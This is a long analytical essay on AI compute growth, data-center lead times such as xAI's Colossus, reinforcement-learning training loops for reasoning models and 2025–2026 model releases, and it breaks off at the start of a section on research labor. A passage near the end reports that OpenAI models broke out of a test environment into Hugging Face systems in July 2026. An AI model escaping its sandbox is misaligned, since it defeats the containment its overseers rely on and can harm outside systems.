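Spending on research compute has continued to grow. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on it in 2025, and uses a press report that puts Anthropic's spending on training models that year at $4.1 billion. Neither figure shows how much went to final runs. Epoch AI also judges that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

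According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), one of the most important things outsiders do not know is how laboratories divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. This split matters for forecasts because AI systems that think of better ideas may still have to wait for chips to test them on. The extent to which better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments is disputed.

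### Altman's remark about preparing a run

In July 2026, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) published a short report, *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, that gives two versions of a comparison by Sam Altman. According to the headline, all the compute OpenAI had 18 months earlier would now be enough for only one training run. According to the text, the checks before a large run now use as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. Another Chinese site, 中财网, reposted the report on July 29 with the same headline and text.

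The Chinese report does not name the interview, but it was probably an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. The show notes list a segment of less than a minute and a half on "Bottlenecks: Compute, Research, Data", the same subjects Altman discusses in the report. In both the report and The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, which appears to summarize the same conversation, he describes a revival of research ideas over the previous six months. Neither the show notes nor the summary includes the comparison, so its exact wording remains uncertain.

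The version in the text is easier to reconcile with other figures. In January 2025, eighteen months before July 2026, GPT-4.5 was nearly ready for release. Its final run had cost roughly $390 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so checks that cost about as much as that run would take less than 1 percent of the year's budget.

The headline implies a much larger run. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024 and, by Epoch AI's figures, roughly $17 billion in 2025, so three months of all its computing around January 2025 would have cost between about $1.7 billion and $4.2 billion. OpenAI could afford a run of that size in 2026, but as of July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

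If the text is right, the remark is less dramatic than it sounds. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 5-fold a year, or 11-fold in 18 months. At that pace, checks that use as much compute as a full run did 18 months earlier would need about 9 percent of the new run's compute, close to the tenth used by the rehearsal in the example. The true share may be higher because OpenAI's own final runs have not grown so steadily.

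## xAI's Colossus: how long it takes to build the computers

OpenAI planned GPT-4.5 around a cluster that wasn't ready yet, and it may have had to wait for the cluster before starting the final run. Building a cluster of that size usually takes at least a year. The best-known exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models. In early September, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were online and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024).

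### What xAI did not have to build

The first estimates Musk received for building Colossus were 18 to 24 months, and he thought xAI would certainly lose if it took that long, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*. There was no time to construct a building, so xAI looked for an empty factory in good condition and found one that the appliance maker Electrolux had left. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) describes a 785,000-square-foot building that already had a cooling tower, air conditioning and heavy power feeds.

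Musk's companies also had chips on order. Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reported that he had redirected Nvidia chips from Tesla to X and xAI. An Nvidia memo from the previous December mentioned 12,000 H100s. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. It is unclear how many ended up in Colossus. But H100 buyers typically waited tens of weeks for delivery, and 122 days is only about 17 weeks, so xAI had probably ordered many of its chips before that period began.

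The electricity was less ready than the building. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 155 megawatts, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center*. At its launch in July 2024, the site could draw only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4 percent of the chips. xAI made up the difference with mobile gas generators. Michigan Public reported that by September it had at least 18 of them, without air permits. The local utility had approved 50 megawatts of grid power, and another 100 were awaiting approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The site was receiving 150 megawatts by May 2025, according to a utility document cited by Cleanview. With grid power alone, xAI could have needed up to a year to get the full cluster running.

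It is also unclear how much of Colossus was working at each date. On July 22, about 80 days into the project, Musk first said the system was live, but DatacenterDynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* noted that nobody outside the company knew how much of it was running. NVIDIA (2024) said that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, probably on a small part of the cluster.

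xAI then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, in 92 days by its own count. The two phases add up to 214 days, but the timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale in February 2025. The lead time for the whole cluster was therefore about nine months. xAI released Grok 3, the model it had built Colossus to train, in the same month.

xAI used the same approach for its next cluster. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the company bought a Memphis warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling on site less than six months later. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to reach the same point at their site. For power, xAI bought a former power plant across the border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It rented many of the turbines.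 The speed of the first project was therefore repeatable, at least for a company that could find a large empty building, turbines to rent and accommodating regulators.

### The parts of a lead time

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. If TSMC has spare capacity, a laboratory can get tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a cluster. Expanding a chip factory takes about two years, because the most advanced machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then need time to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new factory takes four to five years. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and its customers were still asking for more.

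An AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, and advanced packaging to join them to the processor. A shortage of either can delay finished chips even if TSMC makes enough processors. Memory has been scarce since 2025. Alderson's blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of one common type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December of that year. This type goes into servers and ordinary computers rather than AI chips, but the same few companies make both kinds of memory. Alderson expects supply to improve substantially only in 2028, when new factories open.

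A grid connection for a large data center can take years, because the utility has to make sure other customers still have enough power. In January 2025, the head of the Memphis utility warned that xAI's plan for a million chips might be impossible without new infrastructure (Fortune, 2025). Building a power plant instead may not save time, since the largest US plants have taken two to six years.

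Building the data center itself usually takes one to two years. For the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Once the roof is finished, workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes this takes 150 days unless it has better information. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months after hardware was delivered to start earning income from it, but by the end of the year it needed only weeks. According to R&D World, engineers at Colossus had to deal with faulty cables and mismatched firmware, the basic software built into the machines. They also installed large batteries, because training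 makes power demand jump by 10 or 20 megawatts at a time.

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the lead time is shorter than their sum. In a simplified case, installation starts when both the building and the chips are ready, and the computer can run once it has power:

lead time = the longer of (building or chips, whichever takes longer, + installation) and (power)

The next table uses invented but realistic numbers, in months, with three months for installation.

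| Situation | Building | Chips | Power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site with grid power | 15 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Temporary generators | 15 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Generators and an existing building | 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Generators, an existing building and chips already on order | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Faster chip deliveries would make no difference in the first two cases, because the chips would sit unused until the building or the power was ready. Colossus resembles the last case. Most of the usual lead time had passed before the project began, while other people built the factory and its power lines and Nvidia's customers waited for chips.

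### Why larger investments may take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times grow with the size of a laboratory's compute stock and that this would soon slow the stock's growth. It estimated the following delays:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
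| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As investment grows 10,000-fold, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by about four and a half years. Epoch AI's best guess was therefore that each tenfold increase in the stock adds about a year. The estimate is loose, and the same article later uses 8 months, with 4 months as a plausible alternative.

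A long but constant lead time, like a long windup time, causes only one delay, because orders can overlap. Growth slows if lead times keep rising, and it slows further if investors hesitate. Epoch AI thought hesitation was likely because nobody knows how much money a far larger computer would earn. It expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, then wait for the resulting products to reach customers before deciding on the next expansion.

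OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. The table shows when OpenAI's compute would reach two larger sizes if each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time.

| Assumption | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times stay the same | mid-2028 | spring 2031 |
| Lead times rise, but OpenAI keeps ordering on the old schedule | mid-2029 | spring 2033 |
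| Lead times rise, and investors wait for each step to finish | mid-2029 | spring 2034 |

In the last row, the first step takes one year longer than it used to and the second takes two years longer, for a total delay of three years. If the lead time rose by only 4 months for each tenfold increase, the total delay would be one year.

Epoch AI's own extrapolation has a longer delay, with a $1 trillion stock arriving around 2035 instead of 2030. Neither simple version of the one-year rule produces a five-year delay, so the result depends heavily on how the delays add up. The middle row is probably closest to how laboratories have behaved since. Lenders agreed to much of the financing for Anthropic's data centers before its revenue took off, which suggests the lenders did not wait for the results of each expansion.

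### How runs can grow faster than the stock

The argument applies to a laboratory's whole stock of chips, but a final training run uses only part of that stock. If the laboratory devotes a larger share to final runs, they can grow faster than the stock does. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this would let laboratories keep making their runs five times as large each year for another one to two years.

OpenAI appears to have had plenty of room to give final training runs a larger share of its compute, since Denain and Wu found that they took only about a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024. If spending grows 2.2-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, total computing power grows about 3-fold a year. For final runs to grow 5-fold a year, their share has to rise by two thirds each year, from 10 percent to 17, 28, 46 and 77 percent over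 four years.

In theory, a laboratory could do this for four years, but in the fourth year the compute left for experiments and other research would grow by only about a quarter, after nearly doubling or more than doubling in earlier years. Developers would then have to design much larger models with little more evidence than before. Epoch AI's shorter estimate therefore seems reasonable, especially since runs are also approaching the point where training for longer stops being worthwhile.

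### The evidence from 2026

By late 2026 there was no clear sign of the predicted slowdown. In June, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
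|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Growth may therefore have sped up, but the evidence is weak. The newer trend comes from only ten records, and when Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. That range includes the older rate of about 2.5-fold.

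Some of the growth comes from chips that do more calculations with the same electricity. The rest comes from additional power, which utilities and builders have to deliver. The record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months, or increased about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Growth in the size of the largest site will probably pause. Colossus 2 was still the largest in November 2026, and Epoch AI expected nothing much larger until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend as two very large sites open. If Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, it will be about 30 percent below the fitted trend, or roughly four months late. Hyperion's schedule has also shortened since 2025, when Epoch AI used it as an example of a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030.

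A laboratory's largest site is only indirect evidence of its total stock of computing power, which can be spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's stock grew about 4-fold a year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 argument started from spending growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and that rate has since risen to about 3-fold.

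The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth in 2023 to the surge of orders after ChatGPT and GPT-4. It found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but this was not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap before Nvidia's next chips. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

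Laboratories have increased their computing power faster than chip production has grown by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two largest laboratories start with 20 percent and grow 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry. Continued 4-fold growth would require world investment in chips and data centers to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

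These figures are strong evidence that a slowdown had not begun by 2026, but weaker evidence about 2027 and 2028. Projects of $10 billion to $30 billion have lead times of two to three years, so much of the capacity that investors approved in 2025 has yet to open. A memory shortage could also delay the chips for a finished building.

### Customers and researchers compete for the same chips

A growing stock of chips does not help research if customers use all the new ones. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens of text per second at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. The figure depends mainly on how much material the model has to read for each request. Demand could have been between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Demand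 was growing about 10-fold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity was tripling each year.

For short requests, the highest estimate of demand would overtake capacity in about a year and a half. For long requests, such as those from AI agents working through large amounts of code, that estimate was already eight times capacity. The demand figures are rough because they rely partly on the total tokens that Google and other companies process, which mixes small and large models, and partly on a guess that software engineers everywhere might use AI as heavily as those at Apple and Meta.

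Capacity for agents has since grown faster than compute. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had risen 4.6-fold in a year while compute rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore served about 1.8 times as many tokens as a year earlier. In July, Evans argued in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage was temporary, because it came mainly from a sudden rise in one use, software development, and because a trillion dollars or more of new data centers was on the way.

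The effect on research depends heavily on such efficiency gains. Suppose a laboratory has 9 units of compute and uses 3 for customers and 6 for research, which is roughly how Anthropic divided its spending in the first half of 2026. A year later the laboratory has 36 units, and its customers want ten times as many tokens.

| Tokens served per unit of compute | Compute for customers | Compute for research |
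|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 30 | 6 |
| 1.8 times as many | 17 | 19 |

Without the improvement, the laboratory quadruples its compute and has no more for research than before. With it, research compute more than triples.

A laboratory can also protect its research by raising prices or limiting use. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours, and some of its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding product worse, according to Second Thoughts. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

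Anthropic also got a large cluster without waiting for construction, by agreeing in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was by then equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Second Thoughts reported that xAI, which had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was losing important staff and could not make use of Colossus 1 itself. Although xAI had built its computers faster than its competitors, its models were not ahead of theirs.

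## From o1 to GPT-5: improving a model without a larger base run

A lab waiting for a new cluster can keep improving the model it already has. OpenAI has done this since 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model, often called a base model, and reinforcement learning then improves how it uses those steps. OpenAI made large gains this way within months, without a larger pretraining run.

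### Three models in eleven months

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 that December. It announced o3 on December 20 (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and released it on April 16, 2025. GPT-5 followed on August 7. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-4o is the ordinary chat model OpenAI used for comparison. A dash means these publications give no comparable score.

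| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (high-school math contest) | 9% | 74% | – | – |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 89% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 808 | 1,673 | 2,724 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | – | – | 69% | 75% |

The Codeforces ratings correspond to the 11th, 89th and 99.8th percentiles of human competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

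These improvements took little extra training compute by the standards of the time. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor and attributes o1's gain over it to the new training method. OpenAI (2025) reported using ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that o3's total training compute was less than three times GPT-4's.

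OpenAI has not published absolute figures for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's R1 models, which performed about as well as o1, give some idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, about 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain the base model. DeepSeek reported 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a related model, or less than 4 percent of the pretraining total. By either figure, most of the compute went into pretraining, which DeepSeek had already done.

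Part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When answers were the same length, reinforcement learning helped somewhat, but most of the improvement required about 30 times as many tokens per answer. A developer therefore saves time and money on training but pays more each time someone uses the model. More training can lower that cost. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored higher than o3 with 22 percent fewer output tokens.

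The short intervals between these models don't include the time spent developing the method. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so the first one took a year or more.

### How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next attempts.

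Khatri, Madaan and colleagues gave exact settings for such a loop in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In most of their experiments, a model attempted 48 math problems 16 times each, which makes 768 attempts per update. An attempt scored 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The computer then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

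advantage = score of the attempt − average score for that problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

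A developer can start this loop from any saved model and stop it whenever the results are good enough. To prepare for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning from a checkpoint of o1, focusing on programming problems. This raised the model's Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807. A hand-designed procedure for choosing among many candidate programs raised it to 2,214. o3 reached 2,724 with more general reinforcement learning and no such procedure. It had learned some of the same tricks, such as checking a fast program against a slow but simple one.

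The loop can also take few steps. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates, compared with about 1.15 million in the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, to continue OpenAI's pattern of 100-fold increases in compute. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5's final training very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, released less than six months earlier.

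Epoch AI's main explanation is that reasoning training gave a much better return. Until about September 2024, most developers spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about 10-fold and still get the same performance:

| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
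| Reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The dollar amounts are only illustrative, and the saving varies from one benchmark to another. It also leaves out the cost of experiments.

OpenAI could have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks. A large model takes more time and compute to work through each task, and another large pretraining run would have added months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A smaller GPT-5 was also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

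OpenAI has not confirmed any of these reasons. The estimate that GPT-5 used less compute is better supported than the explanation of OpenAI's motives.

### How many updates fit into a month

The time an attempt takes limits how fast the loop can run. In the simplest version, all the attempts in a batch must finish before the model can learn from any of them, and the next batch has to wait for the updated model. If scoring and updating take no time,

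updates per month = length of the month ÷ length of the longest attempt

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, or 720 hours. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to make 7,400 updates, the number in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues.

| Length of an attempt | Updates in 30 days | Time for 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 5 days |
| 40 minutes | 1,080 | 7 months |
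| 10 hours | 72 | 8.4 years |

If scoring and updating take another minute, the first figure falls by half, to 21,600 updates, while the last hardly changes. More chips would allow more attempts at the same time but wouldn't shorten a ten-hour attempt, because the model writes one token after another and may have to wait for a program to run or a web page to load.

Attempts of 40 minutes are realistic for current models. In simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75. Most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues limited attempts to about 14,000 tokens, which take less than two and a half minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. This part of the windup will grow as models take on longer work, unless they also get faster, as GPT-6 Astra did.

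A long attempt also gives the model little to learn from. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas a ten-hour attempt may end in a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

### Learning from attempts that started earlier

Developers can avoid much of the waiting by using asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some chips generate attempts while others update the model. The updates therefore use attempts that slightly older versions of the model started.

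Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the more common one, the model generates a large batch and the computer makes several updates from it. In the other, PipelineRL, the generating chips never stop. They load the new parameters as soon as an update is ready and continue their unfinished attempts. Both methods reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed much less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

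The updating chips can run only so far ahead, because attempts by a much older version of the model are a poor guide to what the current one needs to learn. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the updates run at most 8 steps ahead. If the same limit worked for ten-hour attempts, a laboratory could make 8 updates every ten hours, or 576 a month instead of 72. It would need eight times as many attempts in progress, so extra chips would help until it reached that number. A run of 7,400 updates would still take almost 13 months. The evidence for a limit of 8 comes from short math problems, and nobody has shown that it suits such long tasks.

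Another remedy is to cut off the longest attempts, so that one very slow attempt does not hold up the rest. Khatri and colleagues did this by inserting an instruction to stop thinking and answer. However, when they raised the maximum length from 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Developers could also make fewer updates, each using a larger batch of attempts. Larger batches raised final performance in the study.

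### Building the tasks

This kind of training requires many tasks, each with a reliable way to score the result. For computer work, developers have to build an environment, a simulated workplace with the files, programs and tests that the task needs. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this training tenfold every four months, and suggests that the time needed to build environments is one reason they cannot go faster.

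Training problems also become less useful as a model improves, so a stronger model needs harder ones. Khatri and colleagues used 53,000 math problems, enough for about 1,100 updates before any repeated. They permanently removed problems that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time, because it had little left to learn from them, and this improved the result.

Solutions to programming contest problems are easy to score because a computer can run them against a set of tests. Even so, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes selecting problems on a large scale and creating synthetic training data before reinforcement learning begins. Tasks with no clear right answer are harder to score, and Epoch AI was very uncertain how well reasoning training on math and code would carry over to them.

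### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long reinforcement learning run from a short one, as developers already do for pretraining. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They tested design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, first in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and then in runs of 16,000. They measured progress on 1,000 math problems held out of training.

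The share of problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute used)^B)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B describes how steep the curve is. With B = 2, about the value for the paper's final method, a run achieves 10 percent of the gain at a third of the midpoint and 90 percent at three times the midpoint. At ten times the midpoint it reaches 99 percent, so further compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

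Some changes raised the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's last calculation with more precise numbers raised it from 52 to 61 percent of the problems. Other changes, such as different ways of averaging the scores, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. As in pretraining, methods that looked better in short runs sometimes did worse in long ones.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the result at 100,000. This is good evidence for the method, but the prediction covers only a doubling of compute, while the one for Llama 3.1 405B covered a factor of almost 4,000. Most of the experiments also used only math and a small model, and the curve does not show how well the model will do on other kinds of work.

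The choice of base model made a large difference. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to include these results, ranks model size as the most effective of the four uses of extra compute that the study tested. Dividing a batch differently between problems and attempts per problem had little effect. Khatri and colleagues expected clearer differences with much larger batches, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to scale the compute used for attempts.

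### When the gains become expensive

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow 10-fold in a few months because it started as a tiny part of the training total. The next table assumes it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and shows how each further 10-fold increase changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
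| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

The first two steps together barely double the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the laboratory's whole training budget, which Epoch AI estimated was growing roughly 4-fold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach this limit within a year or so. If o1 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1 is estimated to have used, and that amount grew 10-fold every four months, it would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs, in roughly nine months.

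Ord made a stronger version of the argument in November 2025. In OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model think 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. He estimated that a 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a 3-fold increase in thinking time, and a 10,000-fold increase about as much as a 100-fold one. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before the cost became prohibitive.

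The arithmetic behind the total is hard to dispute, but the estimate of how little each increase in compute achieves is less certain. Ord read it from a few published charts, mainly for one math contest, and it applies when compute is the main thing that changes. Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods and larger base models can raise the whole curve of performance against compute. By Ord's argument, then, a laboratory that keeps training the same base model in the same way should see its progress slow.

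### The releases of 2025 and 2026

Public releases did not slow down. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and presented Mythos Preview about two months later. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out one week after another Anthropic model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted people probably found it hard to tell the new models apart.

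Few of these releases are known to rest on a new base model:

| Model | Date | New base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes, according to a press report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Unknown |

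Mythos Preview's price was about five times that of Anthropic's earlier models, and Todd inferred from this that it was about five times as large. If it was a different size, it needed its own pretraining or at least a distillation run, but price is weak evidence of size.

If The Next Web's report *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is right, OpenAI went almost 14 months between releases of fully retrained base models. In that time it released a new model every few months, including o3, GPT-5 and several successors.

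OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to years of work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that it was the first model to train on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas. GPT-4.5 probably used fewer and older chips, so Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5 has probably come true, although the length of GPT-6's training run is not public. GPT-6 arrived only about five months after GPT-5.5, while preparing and training GPT-4.5 took at least 16 months. If GPT-6 has a new base model, work on it almost certainly overlapped with work on GPT-5.5.

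In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, reported that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. GPT-6 Astra still came out a little under two months after GPT-5.6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Engadget thought it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while, but GPT-6.2 followed about two months later.

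Capabilities did not stall either. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and using software flaws, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rule out a general slowdown by late 2026, but they are a poor test of the argument about reinforcement learning. OpenAI had retrained its base model at least once by then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much of its recent training compute went to reinforcement learning. The return to new base models would be expected if more reinforcement learning on the old ones had begun to yield less improvement per unit of compute, but new data centers gave laboratories a reason to do larger runs anyway.

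## Whitfill and Wu's estimate: can research labor replace experiments?

Methods such as OpenAI's reasoning training come from research, which uses both labor and experiments. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, a laboratory could have many times as much research labor with the same number of chips. Progress would speed up a great deal if better ideas and better-designed tests could replace experiments. If every idea still needed a large test, the AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and a new model would take almost as long to prepare as before.

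### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (the Greek letter sigma). A standard formula uses it to combine research compute K and research labor L into a single amount of research effort:

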